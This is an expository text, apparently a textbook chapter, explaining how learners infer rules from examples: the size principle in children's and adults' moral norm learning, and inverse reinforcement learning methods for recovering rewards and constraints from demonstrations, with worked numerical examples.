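In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested the size principle more directly by varying the size of the narrow hypothesis. Many psychologists think people are biased to see rules as binding only on a particular group. Partington and colleagues asked whether people could instead infer such narrow rules from the statistics of the examples.

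Their 480 adult participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video highlighted four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each one as breaking a rule. The participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The four rule breakers' group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the island's population. When it made up all of the population, the participants were asked about a member of an unfamiliar group.

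Let β be the sampled group's share of the population. The narrow rule is β times the size of the wide one, so four examples favour it by a factor of (1/β)⁴. A learner with no initial preference would therefore give the wide rule a probability of β⁴/(1 + β⁴). The table compares this prediction with the share of adults who applied the rule to the other group. The last column gives the prior odds in favour of the wide rule needed for the model to match the adults.

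| Sampled group's share of the island | Wide rule, unbiased learner | Wide rule, adults | Prior odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | 2.3 to 1 |

The adults responded to the size of the group, as the principle predicts. A fixed tribal bias can't explain this, because the two groups wore ribbons equally often in every condition. But the adults chose the wide rule far more often than the model predicted. Partington and colleagues attribute the difference to a prior that favours wide rules, perhaps an overhypothesis that rules apply to everyone unless people learn otherwise. A learner needs some such prior to generalise, because one that gave every possible set the same prior would forbid only the four cases it had seen.

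Even so, no single prior fits all four rows. The prior that fits the larger groups would give the wide rule less than a 1% probability in the first row, where 28% of adults chose it. Careless answers may explain part of this gap, since in 8% to 17% of answers, participants said the rule did not apply even to another ribbon wearer from the sampled group. Some participants may also have doubted that the examples were a random sample of the violations.

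Partington and colleagues ran the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds gave the narrowest answers in 33% of usable trials when the group was small and in 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both conditions, although the rules they stated in their own words were somewhat sensitive to group size. Younger children are thus the least inclined to limit a rule to one group, the opposite of what we would expect if they had an early tribal bias.

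### Where the examples come from

The derivation of the size principle assumes *strong sampling*, in which the examples are drawn from the true hypothesis. For instance, a die can only produce numbers on its own faces. Under *weak sampling*, the examples come from another source and someone then labels them.

Suppose the friend on the phone, instead of rolling her die, draws numbers from a hat containing 1 to 10 and says whether each one is on her die. She draws 3, 5, 2, 6 and 1, and answers yes every time. Her chance of drawing those numbers doesn't depend on which die she owns, and she would answer yes to all five with either a six-sided or a ten-sided die. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her answers leave the odds between the two dice unchanged.

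More generally, let q(x) be the probability that item x comes up, regardless of the rule. Every hypothesis that fits the labels gives the examples the probability q(x₁) × q(x₂) × … × q(xₙ), which doesn't depend on the size k. One advantage of weak sampling is that the hat may produce an 8, and a "no" would then rule out the ten-sided die.

Parents tend to speak up when they notice a violation, so a child hears about violations roughly in proportion to how often they happen and are noticed. Their frequency therefore matters more than the number of possible violations. Let f be the share of scoldings that would be about allowing harm if the wide rule were true. Each scolding about an act favours the narrow rule by a factor of 1/(1 − f). If f is one half, ten such scoldings favour the narrow rule by 1,024 to 1. If f is 1%, ten favour it by only 1.1 to 1, and it takes 69 to reach 2 to 1.

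Nichols draws on a corpus of recorded conversations with children. According to May, the corpus suggests that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. This supports the narrow reading only if adults who disapproved of allowing a violation would mention it fairly often. They may rarely mention it because it is hard to notice. When a child breaks a vase, adults can easily tell who did it, but they may not know which other child could have caught it.

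People seem to take account of where examples come from. In a separate 2007 study, Xu and Tenenbaum taught children and adults new words in two ways. Either a knowledgeable teacher chose the objects to label, or the learners chose them and then heard the labels. Learners restricted the word to the most similar objects only when the teacher had chosen. A learner should do this if they assume strong sampling when a teacher chooses the examples and weak sampling when they choose their own.

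Preschoolers make a similar distinction when they infer what someone likes. Partington and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which a person took blue flowers from a box that contained mostly red circles. Children aged three and four inferred that the person preferred blue flowers because the choices didn't match the contents of the box. But neither study concerned moral rules, so we don't yet know how a scolded child thinks the examples came about.

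### Acts that no rule mentions

A learner also has to decide about acts that resemble none of the examples. They can assume that an act is permitted unless a rule forbids it (the principle of natural liberty), or forbidden unless a rule permits it (residual prohibition). In *Unspoken Rules* (2018), Nichols and Gaus predicted that people would choose between these assumptions based on how the known rules were phrased, and confirmed this in several experiments.

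In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with 80 adults. The co-authors include Nichols and John Mikhail, a leading nativist. The participants read about a farm with red, yellow, blue and green barns, where the mice have a book of only two rules. For half of the participants, the rules allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns, and for the other half, the rules forbade it. Everyone then rated whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after the two permissions and 5.74 after the two prohibitions.

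People would show this pattern if they assumed that the teacher was being informative. When a teacher lists forbidden barns and leaves out the green one, they can infer that it is allowed, and when the teacher lists allowed barns and leaves it out, they can infer that it is forbidden. Both inferences depend on the list being complete, and people have reason to think it is because the story states that the book has only two rules. Parents don't give children that assurance, so a child whose mother has forbidden two rooms can't be sure that she has thought about the shed.

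Besides the phrasing and their assumptions about the teacher, people seem to rely on expectations about what rules usually cover. *Unspoken Rules* reports that participants who learned one permission and one prohibition still tended to assume that a new act was allowed, though less so when it could do harm.

Stegall and colleagues also gave 40 adults two obligations, that mice had to visit the red barn and the yellow barn. These participants mostly denied that Marky had to visit the green barn (1.32 out of 6) and leaned towards denying that it was forbidden (2.68). Their rating for whether he was permitted to go, 4.02, was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5. In a simplified version with 103 participants aged four to six, children drew the opposite conclusion from obligations. After prohibitions, older children were more likely than younger ones to infer that the new barn was allowed.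 The tendency to infer that an action is allowed when no rule mentions it therefore seems to develop during early childhood, at least in this task.

### Objections to the statistical account

Nichols developed these ideas into a general theory of moral learning in his 2021 book, *Rational rules*. He explains statistically why people think a rule prohibits acts, why they expect the next rule to do so too, and how they come to believe in a principle of liberty. Critics object that moral knowledge is much richer than this. As Partington and colleagues acknowledge, nativists such as Mikhail emphasise that people acquire a duty to rescue, a prohibition on unreasonable risks and the doctrine of double effect, although adults seldom teach such distinctions explicitly. People also accept excuses, such as self-defence, duress and honest mistake. To apply some of these rules, a person has to compare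 what someone did with what they could have done instead.

The size principle alone cannot explain which exceptions to a moral rule people learn. "Don't hit people except in self-defence" is nested inside "don't hit people", so a child who only hears about unprovoked hitting has some evidence for the exception. But if none of the scoldings happened on a Tuesday, the child has the same kind of evidence for "don't hit people except on Tuesdays". Nobody learns that rule, so the learner also needs a prior that favours sensible exceptions, or a list of hypotheses that omits silly ones.

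Nichols accepts that his theory doesn't explain where children get concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, or the hypotheses they build from them. The theory is therefore limited to showing that children can use statistics to select among hypotheses when the right ones are already available. A nativist may reply that the hard part is explaining where those hypotheses come from.

It is also unclear whether children actually learn this way. Heyes (2019), in *Is Morality a Gadget?*, argues that models and laboratory experiments can show how morality could be learned, but that finding out how it is learned requires observing what children see and hear in everyday life. She points out that adults also reveal their moral views unintentionally, through emotional reactions and choice of words, so labelled violations may be only part of the evidence. Heyes is also critical of nativism.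 One of its best-known findings was that infants prefer a shape that helps another up a hill to one that hinders it. She notes that the helper's scenes also featured an attractive bouncing movement, and that only 37% of experiments by other researchers found the preference.

May accepts much of the theory but thinks it must explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can answer that people learn wide rules when they see suitable examples, as the participants trained on omissions did. May's doubts about moral change are harder to answer this way. American attitudes towards gay people shifted across age groups and religious denominations within a few decades, and he doubts that new examples of violations caused the shift. He thinks it mattered more that people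 discovered someone they loved was gay, and could not consistently respect that person's relationship while condemning others like it.

In a related objection, *Learning social rules* accepts that narrow generalisation is perfectly sensible for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but argues that people should test a moral rule against its purpose. A law with a loophole fails to serve its purpose, and it is hard to find any reasonable purpose for giving only men the right to vote. Someone who asks what a rule is for may therefore extend it well beyond the examples, or reject it. If the biscuit rule is meant to spare the other child distress, it matters much less who takes the biscuit.

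According to May, Nichols replies that rules against acts serve human aims better, partly because they are easier to follow and enforce. That is a reason for a society to adopt such rules, but a child who has only seen which acts adults punish can't tell whether the adults care about the acts themselves or about the harm they cause.

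## Recovering a reward from demonstrated routes

A driver who takes the same bridge to work every morning may like the bridge, dislike the tunnel beside it, or care only about arriving early. An observer can't tell which from her route alone. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner knows the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, observes optimal behaviour, and has to find the reward that the behaviour optimises. Ng and Russell intended this both for machines learning a skill from an expert and for scientists working out what reward a natural system is optimising.

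### Why the zero reward always fits

Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s once and following the observed policy π from then on. The policy is optimal if no such one-off change ever helps:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a.

For a fixed policy, Q is a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality that the unknown reward must satisfy. The rewards that satisfy all of them make up the *feasible set*. As in the kitchen, the zero reward is always in this set, because it makes both sides of every inequality zero. Watching for longer doesn't shrink the set, because the inequalities already assume the learner knows the whole policy.

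Ng and Russell therefore chose, among the feasible rewards, the one that maximises the margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, summed over all states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also list an upper limit on the rewards, since doubling every reward would otherwise double the margin, and a penalty of λ times the rewards' total size, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. If λ is too large, the penalty outweighs any gain in margin and the method returns the zero reward.

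The margin is a crude substitute for negative evidence. The data show only that the tunnel is no better than the bridge, but the learner assigns the tunnel a reward as far below the bridge's as the limits allow. It would do the same if the driver had chosen the bridge only once, by tossing a coin.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the choice among rewards. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from other cars. The value of a policy is then

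V(π) = w · μ(π),

where w holds the unknown weights and μ(π) is the average discounted total of each feature under π. Suppose that no weight is larger than 1, and that the differences between two policies' feature totals add up to at most 0.1. Then the values of the two policies differ by at most 0.1, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the expert's feature totals therefore performs about as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants.

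Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for reward weights under which the expert clearly outperforms every policy found so far. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. It stops after a few rounds, when no such weights exist. Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover the expert's reward.

Feature matching is enough for imitation, but many mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals, and the method gives no basis for choosing among them. Imperfect demonstrators also cause problems. According to lecture slides from UT Austin (2021), a margin method from 2006 fails when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives.

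### A probability for every route

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used a principle from statistics to choose between mixtures. Their learner picks the probability distribution over routes that has the highest entropy among all those that match the demonstrator's average features. The entropy of a distribution q is H(q) = −Σ q log q, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly, so this choice adds as few assumptions as possible beyond the averages.

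The same distribution follows from a description of the driver. Suppose that she chooses a probability q(τ) for each route τ so as to maximise her average reward plus the entropy of her choices:

Σ q(τ) R(τ) + H(q).

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, solves this for a single choice among options, and here each route is one option. The probabilities must add up to 1, which introduces a constant η. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

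R(τ) − log q(τ) − 1 − η = 0.

So log q(τ) equals R(τ) minus a number that is the same for every route, and that number has to make the probabilities add up to 1:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all routes τ′.

A route with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The zero reward no longer fits every set of demonstrations, because it now predicts that the driver chooses all routes equally often. If the driver takes the bridge 200 mornings in a row, the zero reward becomes very improbable.

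The normaliser Z supplies the missing negative evidence. After n demonstrations, the logarithm of their probability is

R(τ₁) + … + R(τₙ) − n log Z.

Raising the reward of a route the driver took increases one of the first terms, though it also increases Z. Raising the reward of a route she never took increases only Z, which makes all of her actual routes less likely. More precisely, the effect of a small increase in R(τ) is

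(number of times she took τ) − n × P(τ).

For a route she never took, this is always negative, and it is most negative for the routes that are most likely under the current guess. Similarly, in Horning's language learner, a missing sentence counts for more when it should have been common.

### Three drives through the centre

Take a grid of nine junctions, three by three. The driver starts in the bottom left corner, finishes in the top right, and only ever moves right or up. There are six such routes, and four of them pass through the centre. Suppose that passing through the centre earns an extra reward w and that the routes are otherwise equally good. Then

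P(centre) = 4eʷ / (4eʷ + 2).

The learner sees three drives, all through the centre.

| Extra reward for the centre | Chance of passing the centre | Likelihood of the three drives, relative to indifference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.8 |
| Very large | nearly 100% | 3.4 |

The last figure is (6/4)³, as the size principle would give for a set of four routes against a set of six. It is weak evidence, because an indifferent driver would pass the centre three times in a row about 30% of the time. A learner who initially thought indifference four times as likely as the alternative would still think it more likely.

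Now suppose the learner considers a driver who strongly likes both the centre and the bottom right corner. Five routes satisfy her, and the three drives favour this hypothesis over indifference by only (6/5)³, or about 1.7 to 1. The ratio is low because the hypothesis gives some probability to visiting the corner, which none of the drives did.

A learner that only maximises the likelihood will push w towards infinity here, since each increase raises the likelihood slightly. It needs a prior or more varied data to settle on a finite value. If nine drives in ten pass the centre, the best value of w is about 1.5. If two in three do, it is 0. If only half do, it is about −0.7, so the learner concludes that the driver dislikes the centre even though she often goes there. The estimate depends on how often she passes the centre compared with how often the road layout would take her there if she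 had no preference.

This comparison depends on how the learner assumes an indifferent driver chooses, and that assumption doesn't come from the data. In the maximum entropy model, she picks evenly among whole routes. In another model, she tosses a coin at every junction where she has a choice. Each of the two routes around the edge involves two such choices and has probability 1/4, while each centre route involves three and has probability 1/8. She then passes the centre only half the time, so the same three drives favour a strong liking by 2³, or 8 to 1. The slides from UT Austin criticise an earlier Bayesian method for this bias. It compared actions one at a time and so gave too much probability to routes with few choices.

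The sum Z also includes routes that the driver may not know about. If she thinks the road along the edge is closed, her absence from it reveals nothing about her tastes. (Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs or bad habits need separate treatment.)

Nobody can list all the routes in a real city. A grid of 20 by 20 junctions already has about 35 billion shortest routes. But the learner can work backwards from the destination, with V(s) = 0 there and, at every other junction,

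Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′),  V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) over the available actions.

Here s′ is the next junction, and V at the start equals log Z. The driver takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), so each junction has its own normaliser, exp(V(s)). When all rewards are zero, exp(V) is the number of remaining routes. On the small grid it is 6 at the start, 2 at the centre and 1 at the bottom right corner. From the junction between the start and that corner, an indifferent driver therefore turns towards the centre with probability 2/3. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the average of V over the possible next states replaces V(s′). If later rewards count for less, the discount factor multiplies this term. Maximum causal entropy, a 2010 version of the method, works this way.

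Economists had derived the same choice probabilities from different assumptions. In their models, people always choose the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that only they can see, such as a traffic report on the radio. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the two models predict the same behaviour. One therefore can't tell from recorded choices whether the driver varies her route for its own sake or has private reasons for each morning's choice.

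In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained the model on over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. It predicted the drivers' next turn, their route to a known destination and, from a partly completed trip, where they were heading. Google Maps researchers built the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, estimating a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. The routes it recommended were 16% to 24% better by the researchers' measure of quality.

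### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Suppose that the learner watches for so long that it knows the exact probability of every action in every state. It still can't recover the reward, because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. The best known is *potential shaping*. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

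where γ is the discount factor. Entering a state earns a bonus, and leaving it takes the bonus back. Along a route, each bonus cancels with the next charge, so every route from a starting state s₀ gains the same amount, −Φ(s₀). No comparison between routes changes.

The driver can get to work by turning left at a fork to the bridge or right to the tunnel. In this example, γ = 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else.

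| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left, towards the bridge | 0 | 9 |
| Turn right, towards the tunnel | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the bridge | 10 | 0 |
| Drive through the tunnel | 5 | 5 |

The bridge route is worth 9 and the tunnel route 4.5 under both rewards, so she would drive identically under either. She enjoys crossing the bridge under the true reward, but under the shaped one she enjoys turning left and gets nothing from the bridge itself.

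In 2021 Haoyang Cao and colleagues described every reward that fits a given policy in the maximum entropy model. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, restate the result for rewards that change over time. Without the time subscripts it reads

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)].

The learner can choose any number ν(s) for each state. Every choice gives a reward that fits the policy, and no other reward fits. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers, and knowing the policy perfectly leaves 20 of them free.

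If ν is zero everywhere, the formula becomes r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which rewards the driver for doing whatever she usually does. This is behaviour cloning written as a reward. Like the narrowest candidate in the kitchen example, it can't be ruled out by any amount of watching in the same environment.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward under several models of the demonstrator. They also let the reward depend on the next state, which adds another freedom they call *S′-redistribution*. If an action can lead to several states, the learner can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. It can assign any reward to outcomes that never happen.

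If a demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model, the only ambiguities are potential shaping, redistribution, and the rewards in states she can't reach. A perfect demonstrator reveals less, because her actions show which choices are best in the states she visits, but not by how much. The rewards in other states can take almost any values that don't make it worthwhile for her to leave her usual route. If the household robot's owner never steps on the rug, the penalty for crossing it might be 1 or 1,000.

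Occasional lapses would narrow this down. If she crossed the rug on one morning in 20 and the model were right, the rewards of the two options would differ by log 19, or about 2.9 units. But this only works if the learner already knows how reliably she picks the better option. Someone with rewards twice as large who is half as sensitive to them would behave the same way.

### Harmless here and harmful elsewhere

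Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the learner does with the reward. If it only has to plan the same trip on the same roads, it can use either column of the driver's table. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity that each kind of data leaves in the reward with the ambiguity that each use of the reward can tolerate. A learner can compute an optimal policy in the original environment despite all the ambiguities described above.

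Suppose roadworks swap the two roads, so that turning left leads to the tunnel and turning right leads to the bridge. Under the true reward, the driver should turn right and earn 9. The shaped reward still gives 9 for turning left and adds 4.5 for the tunnel, a total of 13.5, but gives nothing for turning right and crossing the bridge. A learner using the shaped reward therefore turns left and earns only 4.5 under the true reward.

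The learner's mistake was to attach the bonus to the action. If it had recorded the 9 as a reward for arriving at the bridge, however it got there, the bonus would have moved with the road and cancelled as before. Potential shaping in this form is harmless in every environment. But the learner can't tell from the demonstrations that it should record the bonus this way, because turning left and arriving at the bridge always happened together on the old roads. The demonstrations also never included a left turn that ended at the tunnel, so that combination could have any reward.

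Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any state and action whose consequences differ between the old and new environments, a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still have any average value for that action in the new environment. If enough of the environment changes, the demonstrations guarantee nothing, and the result depends on the learner's inductive bias. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the next state.

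A designer could impose a hard bias by allowing only rewards that depend on the current state. This would rule out a reward for turning left, since both turns happen at the same fork and must earn the same reward. That is correct for our driver, who cares about places, but would be wrong for a driver who hates right turns because they cross oncoming traffic.

### Preferring simple rewards

A softer bias is to choose the simplest reward in the feasible set. Shehab and colleagues did this for rewards that change over time, such as those of an animal that explores, becomes thirsty and later heads home. These rewards are even harder to identify, because the learner can choose new values of ν at every time step.

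They tried two methods for finding a simple reward. The first looks for a reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the recording and extends an interval backwards for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour, then begins another. They prove that this minimises the number of changes in polynomial time. The second looks for a reward built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. That problem is much harder, so they solved an approximation of it. Both methods assume the maximum entropy model and known transitions.

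The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares, 50 time steps and rewards that changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy or 8 million recorded trajectories, but on average it found only 3.5 from 1 million trajectories and 1.1 from 200,000. It never reported too many. Its bias towards few changes makes it miss any change that the data don't clearly show. The algorithm also needs far more data than anyone could collect from a person.

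To test whether the rewards transferred, Shehab and colleagues learned a reward from the exact policy on an open grid, then added walls or sticky squares and computed new policies. They scored each policy by the average log-probability it gave to the true agent's behaviour, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
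| From the reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| From an earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| From maximum entropy IRL with a constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| The old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |

The reward with few features did very well, but the true reward consisted of two features, so the bias toward few features suited the task. On the grid with walls, shown in the last row, both older methods did worse than keeping the old policy. Inferring a reward helps in a new environment only if the learner picks a good one from the feasible set.

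### Watching in more than one environment

The learner can also watch the driver after the roadworks. Under the true reward she should switch to right turns, while under the shaped one she should keep turning left, so a few mornings are enough to tell the two apart. Each environment has its own feasible set of rewards, and the true reward must lie in both sets.

How much every first turn earns and how much every crossing earns remain unknown in this example, because she can't avoid making one of each. Villin and colleagues report that, in general, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Not every difference is sufficient. If the city had closed the tunnel instead of swapping the roads, she would have taken the bridge under either reward, and the learner would have found out nothing new about them.

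Skalse and colleagues also consider combining different kinds of data, which helps when each kind leaves different ambiguities about the reward. But in a fixed environment, most kinds seem to leave similar ambiguities, so the researchers see more promise in adding environments. Comparisons between routes, discussed later, can reveal more than demonstrations.

Each new environment requires demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many a learner needs in a single environment. Their learner minimises the gap between the best achievable value under a candidate reward, including entropy, and the reward that the demonstrations earn under it. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the best achievable value is log Z, so this is the maximum likelihood method again.

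When the reward is modelled as a weighted sum of known features and every weight affects behaviour, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n once the number of demonstrations, n, is large enough. The divergence between the learner's routes and the expert's, beyond what would remain under the best reward of this form, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier guarantees for this excess shrank only as 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement required a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

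Behaviour cloning can achieve the same rate if the expert's policy has an equally simple form. Inferring a reward therefore needs less data than cloning only when the expert's aims are simpler to describe than their actions. With either method, more demonstrations never reduce the error in weights that have no effect on behaviour in that environment.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. This makes sense when the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is valuable, as in a driving simulator. Their method first goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain.

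They measure how much an environment reveals by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to small changes in the reward. Demonstrations in that environment can't reveal changes that leave the behaviour the same, such as potential shaping. They assume a finite set of environments, a reward that is linear in known features, and an expert who follows the maximum entropy model with a known amount of randomness. After the first phase, the worst loss across the environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are.

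In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version that skipped the first phase often chose unsolvable mazes, where every goal was walled off. The expert then wandered evenly through the open squares, which showed that none of them was worth more than any other. The learner's choice of maze produced this implicit negative evidence, but interpreting it relies heavily on the model of the expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might follow the left-hand wall or stay in one place, and the learner would then infer that the person likes walls or that spot.

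In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained each method on 100 demonstrations, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 unseen environments, so lower numbers are better. In the first column, the ten training environments were all about equally different from each other, while in the second, some were close together and others were isolated.

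| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, without the first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with the first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the benefit in the first column came simply from using several environments. Choosing among them mattered mainly when the differences between them were uneven. The version without the first phase did best in both columns, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. In both columns, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a cloned policy. This goes against the usual argument for inferring rewards, but the ambiguity results gave reason to worry about it, since the method had no good basis for choosing a reward from the feasible set.

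For environments outside the training set, Villin and colleagues split the possible loss into two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments, so more demonstrations from those environments can't reduce it.

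## Inferring what is forbidden from what is never done

In many tasks, the goal is stated but the prohibitions are not. A taxi firm tells a new driver to reach the address quickly, but doesn't tell her to keep off the pavement. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) studies a learner that knows the reward and how the environment works, but not the *constraints*, which are the states, actions or features that the demonstrator must avoid completely. The learner has to infer them from demonstrations that never violate them.

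A constraint differs from a low reward in that no gain elsewhere can make up for breaking it. An observer can infer a constraint when the demonstrator passes up a higher reward. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) had already used this idea in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They sampled trajectories that would have earned more than the demonstrated ones, and inferred that each must pass through something forbidden. Usually many different constraints could explain why the demonstrator avoided these trajectories, and Scobee and Sastry wanted a way to rank them.

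### Weighing the routes nobody takes

They start from the maximum entropy model, in which a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Let Z(C) be the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all the trajectories τ that a set of constraints C permits. If n demonstrations all obey C, their probability is

P(τ₁, …, τₙ | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τₙ)) / Z(C)ⁿ.

The demonstrations have probability zero if any of them breaks C. The reward is known, so the numerator is the same for every C that the demonstrations satisfy. Among these, the most likely C is the one with the smallest Z(C). Suppose a demonstrator without constraints would have probability p of taking a trajectory that C forbids. Forbidding those trajectories multiplies Z by 1 − p, which makes the n demonstrations 1/(1 − p)ⁿ times as likely.

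The rule is therefore to choose the constraint that forbids the set of trajectories with the greatest total probability, without forbidding any that someone demonstrated. This is the size principle again, with each trajectory weighted by its probability.

A driver with two equally good routes goes right ten times in a row. If the left route is open, the chance of this is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. If it is closed, the chance is 1. A learner that thought closure had a 1% probability beforehand should now raise that to about 91%.

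The evidence changes greatly if the routes differ in reward.

| Reward of the left route, compared with the right | Chance of ten right turns if the left is open | Evidence for closure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units higher | 1 in 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion to 1 |
| Equal | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 2 units lower | 28% | 3.6 to 1 |
| 5 units lower | 94% | 1.07 to 1 |

In the last row, the driver would almost never take the left road even if it were allowed, so her absence from it is almost no evidence that it is forbidden. The learner would need more than 1,000 drives to get as much evidence as ten drives provide when the routes are equal.

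### The best fit forbids everything unseen

Scobee and Sastry themselves point out a serious flaw in the rule. If the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the best fit always forbids every pair that no demonstration contains. Each extra prohibition lowers Z(C) or leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't make the demonstrations less likely as long as no demonstrator did the forbidden thing.

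This can happen with ordinary data. For example, the driver on the three-by-three grid has six equally good routes when every street is open. If she makes three drives, one around each edge and one through the centre, she leaves two of the twelve streets unused. Assuming that both are closed leaves only the three routes she took, which makes her drives (6/3)³, or eight, times as likely.

The mistake won't last here, because she has an even chance of using one of the two streets on her next drive. But a street she has little reason to use could stay on the forbidden list for years.

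The trouble comes from assuming that all sets of constraints are equally plausible beforehand. In the number game, the bare list of four numbers also fitted best, but its tiny prior kept it from being the most probable hypothesis. Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to add a similar bias.

A designer can restrict the learner to a library of plausible constraints. An earlier project by McPherson and colleagues built such a library by calculating which regions were likely to be unsafe. The restriction is a hard bias, so the learner can't find a constraint that the library lacks.

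A softer option is to penalise each additional thing a constraint set forbids. If each closed street made a hypothesis 100 times less plausible in advance, closing two would need evidence of 10,000 to 1, and the three drives provide only 8 to 1. The penalty counteracts the likelihood, which favours sets that permit fewer routes. Comparing all the possible sets is computationally difficult, because even a 9-by-9 grid has 81 squares and therefore more than 10²⁴ sets.

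Scobee and Sastry chose the third remedy, a greedy search. Their algorithm considers only constraints on a single state, action or feature. It adds the one that removes the most probability, recalculates which trajectories remain likely, and repeats. After any number of steps, the chosen constraints remove at least 63% as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

The algorithm stops when the next constraint would barely improve the fit. It measures fit by the KL divergence, which is how far the predicted distribution of trajectories is from the observed one. Adding a constraint lowers the divergence by −log(1 − p), where p is the share of the remaining probability that the constraint removes. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their main tests, the algorithm adds a constraint only if p exceeds about 9.5%.

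This test doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. If a street lies on 10% of a driver's likely routes, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten drives will use it, and the algorithm may then treat it as forbidden. With 100 drives, that chance falls to about 1 in 38,000. But the algorithm will never add a true constraint that removes only 5% of the probability, even after a million drives.

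### A grid and an obstacle

The first experiment used a simulated 9-by-9 grid. Agents travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, moving in any of eight directions, and longer paths earned less reward. The hidden constraints included forbidden squares, a forbidden direction of movement and a forbidden feature, which was a coloured marking on some of the squares. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints of all three kinds, each matching a true constraint.

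The algorithm did not find every constraint. The true system also forbade moving diagonally up and to the left, and no agent ever did so. But an agent heading for the bottom right corner would rarely move that way even if it were allowed, so the algorithm did not infer a ban.

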